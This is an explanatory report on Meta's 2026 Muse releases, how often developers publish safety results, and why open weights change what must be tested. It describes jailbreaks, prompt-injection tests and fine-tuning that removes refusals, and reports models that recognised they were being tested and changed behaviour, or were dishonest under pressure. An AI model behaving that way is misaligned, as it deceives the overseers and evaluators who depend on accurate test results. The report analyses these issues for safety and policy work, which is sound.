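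On the same day, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) introduced the company's new rules for releases, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. The framework covers three kinds of severe risk: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of human control over AI. Meta first tests a model without safeguards. If the model could substantially contribute to one of the framework's catastrophic scenarios, Meta classes it as "high risk". Meta must then add safeguards and test again, and it may release the model only if the remaining risk is "moderate or lower".

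Meta applies the same standards to open models, closed models and models available through an API. In practice the standards should be harder to meet for an open model, because Meta can't count service-level safeguards when it judges the remaining risk.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* runs to more than 150 pages. Its main finding is that the model without safeguards was "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons, because Meta could not rule out that a public release would materially contribute to the scenarios in its framework. Meta then trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added systems to detect persistent misuse and monitor users' behaviour over longer periods. With these safeguards in place, it reassessed the risk as "moderate or lower".

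The cyber and loss-of-control risks were already at that level. Muse Spark solved 65.4% of the hacking challenges in Cybench on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

Meta released Muse Spark because it judged the remaining chemical and biological risk acceptable for "deployment within Meta AI", its assistant. This conclusion is narrower than saying that the model is safe. It depends on safeguards that Meta controls in that product, so it would not apply to a downloadable version.

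Meta tested the deployed system, including its service-level safeguards. The system refused 98% of requests on BioTIER, a test of dangerous biology questions, and 99.4% of those on a test about chemical agents. In its launch post, Meta credited the refusals to filtering the training data, safety training, and guardrails around the model. Someone with only the weights would have the model without those guardrails, and could try to undo the safety training by fine-tuning.

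Muse Spark's trained safeguards also had weaknesses before anyone altered the weights. Meta tested the model against an AI attacker that adapted over several turns of conversation. The attacker got Muse Spark to break content rules in 44.6% of attempts, compared with 37.6% for GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. Muse Spark did better on cyber misuse, where attacks succeeded 9% of the time, compared with at least 31.7% for the other models.

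These results support keeping the weights closed in April, but the same report also contains some evidence against doing so. Meta compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open models on what it calls high-risk bottlenecks, presumably the difficult steps that would hold an attacker back.

| Bottleneck test | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
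| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| Operational execution | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

Model A did slightly better than Muse Spark on biology, equally well on execution and worse on chemistry. An attacker could therefore already download a model that roughly matched Muse Spark on two of the three tests. Publishing Muse Spark's weights may have added much less risk than the "high risk" label suggests. This inference rests on three scores, and Meta's chemistry result is evidence against it.

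It is also unclear how far any of the tests can be trusted. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests AI models for deception, found that Muse Spark recognised it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had seen. Meta investigated and found that this had affected the model's behaviour in three of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities. Meta acknowledged that a sufficiently sophisticated model could make its results look credible, and that tests of behaviour alone couldn't rule this out.

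It isn't clear when Meta first made the full report public. Meta's post of 8 April describes its contents as though the report were already available, but the report is dated 28 April. The later date may be that of a revision, since Samadi notes that the report has a changelog. If not, users had the model for 20 days before they could read the evidence for releasing it. Meta also published a shorter report on Muse Spark Contemplating, a mode in which several copies of the model work together.

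### Muse Spark 1.1, July: still closed, with a wider audience

Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July and offered it to outside developers through an API. According to Fortune (2026), Zuckerberg said Meta's focus was on strong models "at very low cost". The model's safety report is also dated 9 July.

Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) states that version 1.1 solved 92.9% of the Cybench challenges, up from 65.4%. Meta could no longer rule out "high risk" for cyberattacks when it tested the model without safeguards. The finding for chemical and biological risk remained "high risk". With safeguards in place, Meta again rated the remaining risk in every category "moderate or lower".

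The trained safeguards had improved a great deal. Attackers had often beaten the first Muse Spark in one test, and on a revised version of that test their success rate fell from 25.2% to 0.5%. On AgentDojo, which hides malicious instructions in material that an AI agent reads, it fell from 11.9% to 0.7%. Meta tested agents without any outside defences, so the AgentDojo result reflects the model's training and would also apply to an unmodified download.

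Meta supplemented training with new cyber and biological safeguards. It described these as tailored to the API, where it could observe patterns in a customer's requests over time. It withheld some details because publishing them would weaken the protection.

Meta tested up to three versions of the model, depending on the question:

- the model without service-level safeguards
- the full system, with those safeguards
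- a "helpful-only" version that had never had refusal training

The helpful-only version shows what the model can do when it doesn't refuse, so it roughly approximates a downloaded model whose refusals someone has removed. A determined attacker could also train the model to be better at harmful tasks, as OpenAI did when it tested gpt-oss. Meta therefore already had a way to test a model without its refusals three months before it published Muse Spark's weights.

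### Muse Glimmer and Zuckerberg's essay, August

On 10 August Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a group of small models that can run on a laptop. It distilled them from the larger, closed Muse Spark. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* gives the size as 30 billion parameters and the licence as Apache 2.0, which gpt-oss also uses. Nolan's account of the launch mentions no safety report on Glimmer, but Meta may have published one.

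The same day, Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. He called a balance of power "the foundation of safety" and wanted everyone to have superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human ability. He rejected the idea that AI is so dangerous that only an "extreme concentration of power" can make it safe.

He proposed responses to the dangers that Meta's own reports describe. According to InfoCom's *Ο Zuckerberg προειδοποιεί κατά της συγκέντρωσης ισχύος στην εποχή της AI* (2026), he argued that if more people had advanced tools, they would find and fix more security flaws. He also said AI companies should give the government early versions of models during training and provide staff to help repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure. For biological and chemical threats, he wanted policy to focus on the physical production and distribution of dangerous materials and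 on developing treatments faster.

This argument makes it easier to justify open weights for a model with dangerous biological knowledge, because it holds that the main barrier is in the laboratory and the supply chain. It also relies much more on barriers outside AI companies' control than Meta's April report did. That report lowered the risk rating because Meta could make its model refuse harmful requests and monitor for misuse. Faster treatments would help, but Amodei's objection that vaccines take years to produce and distribute applies here too.

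The reporter.gr article *Πέντε πράγματα που πρέπει να γνωρίζετε για το μανιφέστο του Ζάγκερμπεγκ* reports that, under the plan in the essay, Meta's board of directors would approve safety criteria and decide whether new models met them. Zuckerberg wrote that no one, including him, should decide alone how superintelligence develops, and he urged other companies to adopt similar arrangements. InfoCom describes the plan as independent oversight. Zuckerberg chairs the board, so its independence would depend on which directors could vote.

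Meta also announced that it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which Nolan describes as the company's most advanced model on the market at the time. Zuckerberg said he wanted American open models to be the best in the world. He opposed restricting foreign ones and wanted Washington to remove obstacles for American developers instead. He also defended distillation as a way of learning from what anyone can observe, while some other American labs keep even their old models closed for fear of it.

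### Muse Wonder and Muse Spark Open, October

Meta kept its promise about Muse Spark two months later, but first it launched its two most capable models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, both closed. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced them on 12 October. Muse Wonder costs developers $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, according to Clubic's *Meta dévoile Muse & Wonder, ses premiers modèles d'IA « frontier »*. Only subscribers to Meta's coding service can use Muse Wonder Full.

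Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026) reports, citing the model card, that Meta could not rule out high chemical and biological risk without safeguards. With them, Meta assessed the remaining risk as moderate or lower. Clubic adds that the safeguards included special training and classifiers around the model.

The card also includes results on ExploitGym, where a model has to exploit a known software flaw to retrieve a hidden marker. Muse Wonder Full retrieved 92 markers, 21 through the intended flaw and 71 in other ways. Muse Spark 1.1 had scored 0.8% on ExploitGym in July, so the new model is probably much better at breaking into software.

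Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) said that a full report with more safety evaluations would be "available soon". Wonder therefore launched with a model card but without the kind of report Muse Spark 1.1 had on its first day.

Three days later, on 15 October, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the open version of Muse Spark. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as version 1.2. The model has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each token. Meta says the model can run on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers, which have up to 512 GB of memory each. At one byte per parameter, the weights would take up 816 GB of the combined maximum of 1,024 GB.

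The weights come under a new Muse Model License instead of the Apache 2.0 licence used for Glimmer. Meta calls its commercial terms "limited" and says "many developers" can use the model for free, which implies that some can't. The licence gives Meta some control over who profits from a model that anyone can download, as Moonshot's terms for Kimi K3 do for Moonshot.

When Meta launched Muse Spark Open, it published detailed safety results in a model card on the download page and, as with Wonder, promised a full evaluation report "soon". Meta had given the model extra safety training because the weights would be public, and it concluded that the model met its framework's thresholds for release. In its October announcements, Meta calls the framework the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, so comparing this conclusion with April's assumes that the thresholds stayed much the same. The announcement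 of Muse Spark Open does not mention the board's new role.

It also does not establish whether Meta tested the model with its safeguards removed. Meta refers to "strong safeguards" across the risks it measured, but an unmodified model that reliably refuses could produce that result, which would not show how the model behaves after someone fine-tunes it to stop refusing. This matters especially because Meta encourages people to train the model further, and PyTorch describes tools for doing so with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

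### Safety or business?

Safety can explain part of what Meta did between April and October. Persistent attackers succeeded too often against the first Muse Spark and much less often against version 1.1, and Muse Spark Open received further training. This timetable would fit a company that was waiting for better trained safeguards before publishing weights.

However, Muse Spark also became more capable over this period. By July Meta could not rule out high risk in two areas, up from one, and version 1.2 is unlikely to have lost those abilities. An attacker with the weights can also try to remove the improved refusals. The extra training would justify the release only if its effects survived fine-tuning, or if the abilities it restricts added little to what attackers could already get elsewhere.

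Meta could make a reasonable case for the second possibility. In April, one open model slightly outscored Muse Spark on the biological bottleneck test and matched it on operational execution, and in July Moonshot published the stronger Kimi K3. By October, the marginal risk of publishing Muse Spark may have been quite low. But Meta doesn't make this argument in its announcement, which cites extra training and a passing result, so readers can't tell how much each consideration mattered.

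The two October releases also weaken the safety explanation. Meta could not rule out high chemical and biological risk for Wonder without safeguards, but it had found much the same for Muse Spark 1.1. It kept Wonder, the newest model in its family, closed and published the weights of Muse Spark 1.1, an older model from the other family. Chemical and biological risk alone can't explain the difference, though Wonder's cyber abilities might. Wang said that Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology for reasons of "security and performance", according to a Bloomberg report relayed by TechCentral.ie. Performance could easily be a commercial reason.

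The business explanation fits the order of events better. In August, version 1.2 was Meta's best model on the market. By the time Meta published that version's weights, it had released version 1.3 and was selling Wonder, so it had less revenue to lose and competitors had less to learn. OpenAI and Alibaba likewise charge for their flagships and release weaker models for free. Wang had also announced plans to open later versions when Muse Spark launched, before Meta had the improved safety results of July.

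Outside commentators also saw commercial motives for Meta's decisions. The Decoder suggested in April that Meta's huge spending on computing and staff had to start paying for itself, which would favour selling access. By August, Nolan thought open models could help Meta regain momentum, distinguish itself from OpenAI and Anthropic, and gain political support. *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP published in Khaleej Times, notes that lighter American rules for open models would give Meta an advantage over OpenAI and Anthropic. None of these commentators had access to Meta's deliberations, so they can show that the company had commercial motives but not how much those motives influenced its decisions.

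Most likely, Meta chose when to publish the weights largely for business reasons and chose what to do to the model first for safety reasons. Zuckerberg's belief in wide access may well be sincere, but it applied equally in April, when Meta kept Muse Spark closed, and it applies to Wonder now. A full report on Muse Spark Open could strengthen the safety explanation if it shows that the model stays below Meta's "high risk" threshold even after someone removes its refusals.

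The table lists the releases by date, with the reasons that Meta or its executives gave. For the closed models, these reasons mostly explain why Meta considered the launch safe, not why it withheld the weights.

| Model and launch date | Weights | Safety documentation | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark, 8 April | Closed | Safety & Preparedness Report, dated 28 April | Safeguards made the risk acceptable for use in Meta AI |
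| Muse Spark 1.1, 9 July | Closed | Evaluation Report, dated 9 July | Safeguards suited to the API reduced the risk to "moderate or lower" |
| Muse Glimmer, 10 August | Open, Apache 2.0 | Not established | Wide access to AI and competition with Chinese open models |
| Muse Wonder, 12 October | Closed | Model card; full report promised "soon" | "Security and performance", according to Wang |
| Muse Spark Open, 15 October | Open, Muse Model License | Model card at launch; full report promised "soon" | Wide access; the model met the framework's thresholds after extra safety training |

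## How often safety results are published with a model

Meta published safety results for at least four of its five Muse releases in 2026. Large Chinese developers, who make many of the leading open-weight models, rarely publish any. No count seems to cover the whole industry, but researchers have counted Chinese releases, reviewed open-weight models and scored the largest companies on what they disclose.

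### Chinese releases since 2021

In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reported on 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The companies were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI, MiniMax and StepFun. The Indian Express reported the main results.

| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share of 857 |
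|---|---|---|
| A safety result tied to the named model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Such a result available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

The nine releases in the second row are among the 31 in the first. Another 13 releases fit neither the first row nor the last, probably because their documents discussed safety but gave no result specific enough to count.

According to the news site Arab48 (2026), SemiAnalysis researchers read model cards, launch notes and technical reports, looking for a number or a substantive conclusion about a particular model. The result could concern harmful output, attempts to get around safeguards, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. The researchers did not count a statement that the company had trained the model to be safe, or had evaluated it.

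The researchers also didn't apply a main model's result to its other sizes and versions, which greatly lowers the percentage. If a company releases a model in eight sizes and publishes safety results for only the largest, one release in eight has a safety result by SemiAnalysis's method. Counting families of models instead would give one out of one.

The stricter method makes sense because a small version may not refuse harmful requests as reliably as the large one the company tested. But the method lowers the share for companies that release many variants, and companies differ in how they name and divide their models. SemiAnalysis therefore warned against using its figures to rank companies.

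The 857 releases include 116 research models and 741 intended for products. SemiAnalysis recorded which models had public weights, but the headline figures combine open-weight and closed-weight models, so they don't show whether developers disclosed more about one group than the other. The count also begins two years before OpenAI published its system card for GPT-4, when few companies published safety results, so the overall share could hide a recent improvement.

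The figures also don't show how many models went untested. Baptista stresses in *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats* that SemiAnalysis measured public disclosure, and companies may have run tests without publishing the results. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American developers. If someone counted every size and variant that American companies had released since 2021, the share with published safety results might also be low.

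SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model, meaning one near the limit of what current models can do, with public dangerous-capability tests covering all three of cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. This finding doesn't depend on how SemiAnalysis counted variants. Developers could still have published tests in one or two of these areas, but OpenAI and Meta have published broader tests for some of their models.

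Only nine of the 31 results were available by launch, so the other 22 apparently came later. In those cases, if the model was open-weight, people could have downloaded it before they could read about its risks.

### Open-weight families

*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, argued that most evaluation practices were designed for closed models and don't account for risks specific to open weights. It proposed "proportional evaluation" approaches and reviewed 37 families of open-weight models, released from 2025 to April 2026, against them.

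Only one family fulfilled all of the first four approaches. Most fulfilled none, which means at least 19 of the 37.

Paskov and colleagues counted model families, so a developer that released the same model in many sizes didn't weigh more heavily in their results. This avoids the main weakness of the SemiAnalysis count. But a family could fail the review despite having some published safety results, if the tests suited only a hosted model. The review shows that few open-weight developers evaluate their models the way RAND's researchers recommend. It doesn't show that closed-weight developers are more careful, because it has no closed-weight group for comparison.

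### Open and closed developers compared

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of the index, compares companies that publish model weights with companies that don't. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, using one flagship model from each. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, though the researchers had also made several indicators harder to satisfy. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

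According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the five developers with open-weight flagship models outscored the eight with closed ones, overall and in each of the index's three main areas. But among the five, IBM and AI21 Labs, which mainly serve businesses, averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

In the published scores, the difference between open and closed developers disappears without the three highest scorers, IBM, AI21 Labs and Writer. All three sell mainly to businesses, and Writer is a closed-weight company.

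| Approximate average score | Open-weight flagship | Closed-weight flagship |
|---|---|---|
| All 13 companies | 50 (5 companies) | 35 (8 companies) |
| Without IBM, AI21 Labs and Writer | 30 (3 companies) | 29 (7 companies) |

Both comparisons cover too few companies to be strong evidence, but who a company's customers are seems to predict its score at least as well as whether it publishes its weights. Whether a company counts as open or closed can also depend on which model the researchers chose. Mistral publishes the weights of many models, but it counts as closed here, apparently because Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists Mistral Medium 3 as the company's flagship.

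The index also measures much more than safety. It has 34 indicators on the data, computing power and other resources that went into a model, and 36 on how the company distributes it and how people use it. Only ten directly concern the model's risks and the measures taken against them. One of these covers whether the developer evaluated the risks before release and published the results at release, which is close to what SemiAnalysis counted. Open-weight developers earn a point for publishing weights, and can easily earn others for details such as the model's size, which anyone who downloads the model can find out. A higher total is therefore weak evidence that a company publishes more about safety.

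Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to publish some evaluations of their flagship models' capabilities and risks. This is compatible with SemiAnalysis's 3.6%, because companies have most reason to document their flagships, and SemiAnalysis also counted smaller and more obscure models. Wan and colleagues' main complaint was about quality. Companies often described their methods in too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, and only some let outsiders test a model before release.

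A narrower index gives a different ranking. In December 2025, a panel of experts graded eight companies on subjects including risk assessment and safety frameworks for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI. Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test* reports that Anthropic came slightly ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three keep their flagship models closed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) places xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud well behind them, and finds major gaps in these five companies' disclosures about risk assessment. Most of the five had published the weights of important models, but xAI's main models were closed.

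The two indexes differ on open developers partly because they measure different things and partly because they include different companies. IBM and AI21 Labs, which raise the open-weight average in the first index, are not in the second.

Changes within a company also help show that the two decisions are separate. Meta's score in the Transparency Index fell by 29 points between 2024 and 2025, losing roughly half its earlier total, although the company was still publishing weights. In 2026 it published its long report on the closed model Muse Spark. AI21 Labs' score in the index rose from 25 points in 2023 to 66 in 2025.

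This evidence suggests that whether a model's weights are public is a poor guide to whether its developer publishes safety results. The most capable open models tend to come with less safety information than the most capable closed ones, because many of the open models come from China and the closed ones come from a few American companies that publish long reports. But this difference could be due to national rules or company habits rather than the weights. OpenAI published both the weights and safety results of gpt-oss, and Meta did the same for Muse Spark Open.

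*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of research on AI evaluation, recommends reporting separately on a model's documentation, its measured behaviour and access to the model itself. In a single "openness" score, credit for publishing weights can offset missing safety results.

### Releases with late or missing results

DeepSeek released V3.2 with open weights in December 2025 and said that it came close to the best American models. Shakeel Hashim's *The problem with DeepSeek*, published in Transformer, points out that the model's documentation mentioned no pre-release safety evaluations. Hashim concluded that DeepSeek did not appear to have run any, but accepted that it might have done so privately.

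The second possibility has some support. According to Arab48, DeepSeek says in a general document about its models that it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks. But this statement doesn't show whether DeepSeek tested V3.2, or what it found.

Hashim thought V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, but he was more worried about a later model. A developer that doesn't test each release may release a dangerous one without noticing, and it can't recall the weights afterward. His example was the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. After its release, people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material. The model was eventually withdrawn, but copies still circulate.

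Closed-weight developers have also released models before documenting them. Stanford University (2025) reports that Google was significantly late in releasing the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5. British lawmakers questioned the delay because Google had publicly committed to releasing such documents. Stanford also reports that Meta never released a technical report for Llama 4, whose weights were public.

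Google could still have restricted Gemini if it had found a problem, but people were using the model during that time without the information Google had promised.

xAI's low score in the Transparency Index also needs some context. The index team scored Grok 3, but in September 2025 xAI had already published a seven-page card for a newer closed model. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports that, with its safety instructions in place, the model answered almost none of the harmful requests in xAI's main refusal test. It also gives some unflattering results. On MASK, a set of 1,000 questions that test whether a model will lie under pressure, the model was dishonest 47% of the time when it reasoned before answering and 63% when it didn't.

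The card has its own weaknesses. xAI tested a "near-final" version of the model instead of the exact one it released. The card also contradicts itself about safeguards against lying. In one passage, xAI says it has added an instruction to be honest to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's message. In another, it says the prompt it actually uses contains no such explicit instruction. Because xAI published the card, outsiders at least have a chance to notice the contradiction.

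The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that Google, xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had published fuller safety frameworks. These are a company's rules for managing risk, so they don't replace safety results for a particular model. The Indian Express notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some major launches, which implies that coverage is still incomplete.

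Even results that accompany a launch may not cover the version people use. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested its safeguards and, after six hours of expert work, found a universal jailbreak, a method for getting around them across many requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly check the final configuration.

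### Why companies publish or withhold results

Outsiders can hold a company to a public promise. Google drew criticism over Gemini 2.5 because it had not published documents it had promised. A company that has promised nothing avoids that kind of criticism, and in December 2025 DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had no public safety framework.

Laws can require companies to do what they had previously only promised. The Future of Life Institute links the fuller frameworks of 2026 to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union. SemiAnalysis says that China's binding rules mainly cover applications and their effects on users, and do not require developers to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities or publish the results. China's updated AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2026, warns that models may deceive evaluators or hide their abilities,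 but it sets no binding requirements based on a model's capabilities.

Chinese companies don't necessarily face weaker rules in every respect. Asia Financial reports that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers praised China's binding requirements for labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. Complying with these rules doesn't produce the kind of document SemiAnalysis was looking for. If China's rules explain much of the 3.6% figure, a change in Chinese law could raise it quickly.

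Customers can also push companies to disclose more. A bank or hospital that buys a model may need to explain the purchase to its own regulators, while someone using a free chatbot rarely asks for documentation. This could help explain why IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs scored highest in the Transparency Index, although Amazon, which also sells mainly to businesses, scored much lower.

Reputation seems to have a limited effect on how much companies disclose. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and all scored near the middle of the index. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to seek a very high one. A company can get much of the reputational benefit from publishing a respectable report, even if the report omits the details others would need to check it.

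Testing and documentation also take time. The nine companies in the SemiAnalysis count together released about a dozen models a month. Running a standard set of automated refusal tests on each one would take fairly little effort, but some system cards take months of expert work. Even filling in someone else's form can take too much time, which may partly explain why only 30% of the companies that the index team contacted for its 2025 edition agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Companies may also have expected to score badly under the harder indicators.

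A company that holds back a model until its safety report is ready can lose customers and attention to a competitor that is about to launch. It can avoid this loss by publishing the report after launch, as when Meta launched Muse Wonder and Muse Spark Open with their full reports still to come. A company that delays every report this way gets most of the commercial benefit of not writing any.

Some secrecy is reasonable, as when Meta withheld details of its API safeguards. But a company can usually publish a test's overall score without publishing the dangerous questions, as xAI did for virology and hacking tests.

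Developers of open-weight models have an extra reason to keep bad results private, or to skip the tests that could produce them. Meta could offset its "high risk" finding for Muse Spark with safeguards on its own servers. A developer with the same finding about an open model would have to show that the model's training would withstand tampering, argue that the release added little to existing dangers, or keep the weights closed.

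## Why public weights change what must be tested

A system card for a hosted model reports how well several safeguards work together, and most of them run on the developer's servers. Someone who downloads the weights gets only the model and can change it. The card's results may therefore be accurate for the hosted service but poorly predict how a downloaded copy will behave.

### One request, hosted and private

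Suppose someone asks a hosted model how to make a dangerous virus spread more easily. An input filter may block the message. If the message gets through, the model should refuse, because its developer trained it to. If the model answers anyway, an output filter can stop the answer from reaching the user. The company also monitors conversations over time, which helps it notice someone who splits a dangerous project into innocent-looking questions, and it can ban the account. CBS News describes a case in which people used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic said it banned and reported accounts that misused its AI, then used the findings to strengthen its safeguards.

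If the same person runs an open-weight model on their own computer, the trained refusal is the only one of these safeguards that comes with the weights.

| Safeguard | Hosted model | Private copy | Private copy after tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Yes | Only if the user adds one | Only if the user adds one |
| Trained refusal | Yes | Yes | Weakened or gone |
| Output filter | Yes | Only if the user adds one | Only if the user adds one |
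| Monitoring by the developer | Yes | No | No |
| Account ban | Yes | No | No |

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) says developers should still consider releasing filters along with the weights, since well-meaning users benefit from them. But anyone who has the model can trivially switch the filters off. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on open-weight models are "effectively meaningless". This is too strong for trained refusal, which takes some effort to remove, but it is about right for the other safeguards.

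A refusal rate measured on a hosted service can be much higher than the model would achieve alone, because the service also filters inputs and outputs. Suppose the input filter, the model's refusals and the output filter each miss one dangerous request in ten, independently of the others. The hosted service then answers one dangerous request in 1,000. A private copy without the filters answers one in ten, and a copy whose refusals have also been removed answers all of them. Real safeguards can fail on the same disguised request, so hosted protection is usually weaker than this calculation suggests.

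### How long trained refusals last

Refusal training seems to change a model's behaviour much more than its knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier explanation that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities the model already has. A little more fine-tuning can bring those abilities back.

Several findings fit this explanation. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found in *International AI Safety Report* that fine-tuning a model on fewer than 100 examples could reverse "unlearning". Unlearning is meant to remove harmful knowledge from a model after training, so it should be harder to reverse than a habit of refusing. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that as few as ten unrelated examples can reverse some of the best unlearning methods, and concludes that unlearning hides hazardous knowledge instead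 of removing it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute estimate that ordinary safeguards can be removed in minutes with a few dozen examples.

These figures show how little effort tampering takes, but not how dangerous the resulting model is. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues tried to measure that danger in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), a study from the research organisation FAR.AI. They tested five Llama-3 models (1 billion to 405 billion parameters) and five Qwen-2.5 models (0.5 billion to 72 billion). They removed the safeguards by fine-tuning and, for most models, also by a method that suppresses refusals without further training, then compared each model before and after.

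They used two measurements. Accuracy (A) is the share of correct answers on a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons, whose questions are harmless in themselves. Compliance (C) is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers, including 283 about biological weapons. Multiplying them gives a rough score for "effective dangerous capability":

**E = A × C**

On biology, accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, but it raised compliance with dangerous requests from typically under 5% to up to 95%. If compliance went from 5% to 95%, the largest model's score would rise from about 0.04 to 0.81 and the smallest model's from about 0.03 to 0.52.

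The "safety gap" is the difference between the two scores, and it grew with model size in both families. Tests of the original models would not have shown this, because most of those models scored below 0.05 regardless of size. The larger models had more knowledge but still refused, so they looked about as safe as the small ones.

Dombrowski and colleagues also fine-tuned models on harmless examples, because earlier research had found that this can weaken refusals. A hospital that adapts a model to its own paperwork could therefore unintentionally make the model less safe.

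The score is only a proxy, because a model that does well on multiple-choice biology may still give poor laboratory advice. Fine-tuning also made the models' answers to ordinary trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, but the other removal method left answer quality almost unchanged. The study covered only two model families, and neither had safeguards designed to resist tampering.

### Defences and independent tests

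Researchers have proposed dozens of such safeguards and often measure their tamper resistance in fine-tuning steps. Each step adjusts the weights slightly after the model processes a batch of examples. Papers that introduce a defence often report that it survives thousands or tens of thousands of steps. But when other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best survive only several hundred, according to a review by Casper and colleagues cited in *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026).

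*A Few Steps Further* (2026) describes re-tests of two well-known defences, RepNoise and TAR, in which changing the random seed, the learning-rate schedule or the prompt format was enough to overturn conclusions from the original papers. It extends the testing to six defences and raises a simpler problem, which is that the attacker decides how long to train. A defence that holds for only 100 steps doesn't protect against longer training, and most attackers who can train for 100 steps can also train for 1,000.

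Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench, a testing system, to make these comparisons fairer. They ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models. For each combination of model and attack, an automated search tried 40 configurations and kept the most harmful result. They scored answers from 0 to 1 on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. A result counted only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge and reasoning test. Without that limit, some altered models answered everything but were too damaged to be much use to a criminal.

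For each of the 21 models, at least one attack pushed the harmfulness score above 0.74. Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B with published defences, including TAR. Hossain and colleagues got these versions from the defences' developers, so mistakes in rebuilding them can't explain the result.

These are worst-case scores, and a casual user who tries one method once may do less damage. But a developer deciding whether to publish weights has to consider persistent attackers, especially since anyone who succeeds can share the altered copy. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so a practical defence can only make tampering harder.

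### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

A developer can also try to stop a model from learning dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering text about biological hazards out of the pretraining data, the text from which a model gets most of its knowledge. They then compared how well the filtered models resisted fine-tuning on biological hazards with how well models with safeguards added later did.

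According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), filtering made a model more than ten times as resistant as the methods developers apply after pretraining did. Stephen Casper and colleagues add that the filter worked in several stages and used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. It also discarded many harmless documents. Casper and Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering study, also co-wrote this favourable review.

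Filtering probably suits biology because the most dangerous knowledge is specialised, and a model can be good at most tasks without it. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best when it removes a whole scientific or technical domain. It has worked less well on narrow scientific topics and on simple tendencies such as producing offensive text.

Dangerous cybersecurity skills are harder to separate from useful ones. The knowledge that helps someone break into a program also helps its owner repair it, and both depend on general programming ability, which is one of the main reasons people pay for AI models. A developer could remove collections of attack code from the training data, but a model that is good at programming may still be able to reconstruct much of it.

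Filtering doesn't always work for biology either. Casper and colleagues cite research that found OpenAI's filtering for gpt-oss ineffective. They can't say exactly why it failed when another attempt succeeded, because model cards often omit how much data the developer removed and how much computing it used for filtering.

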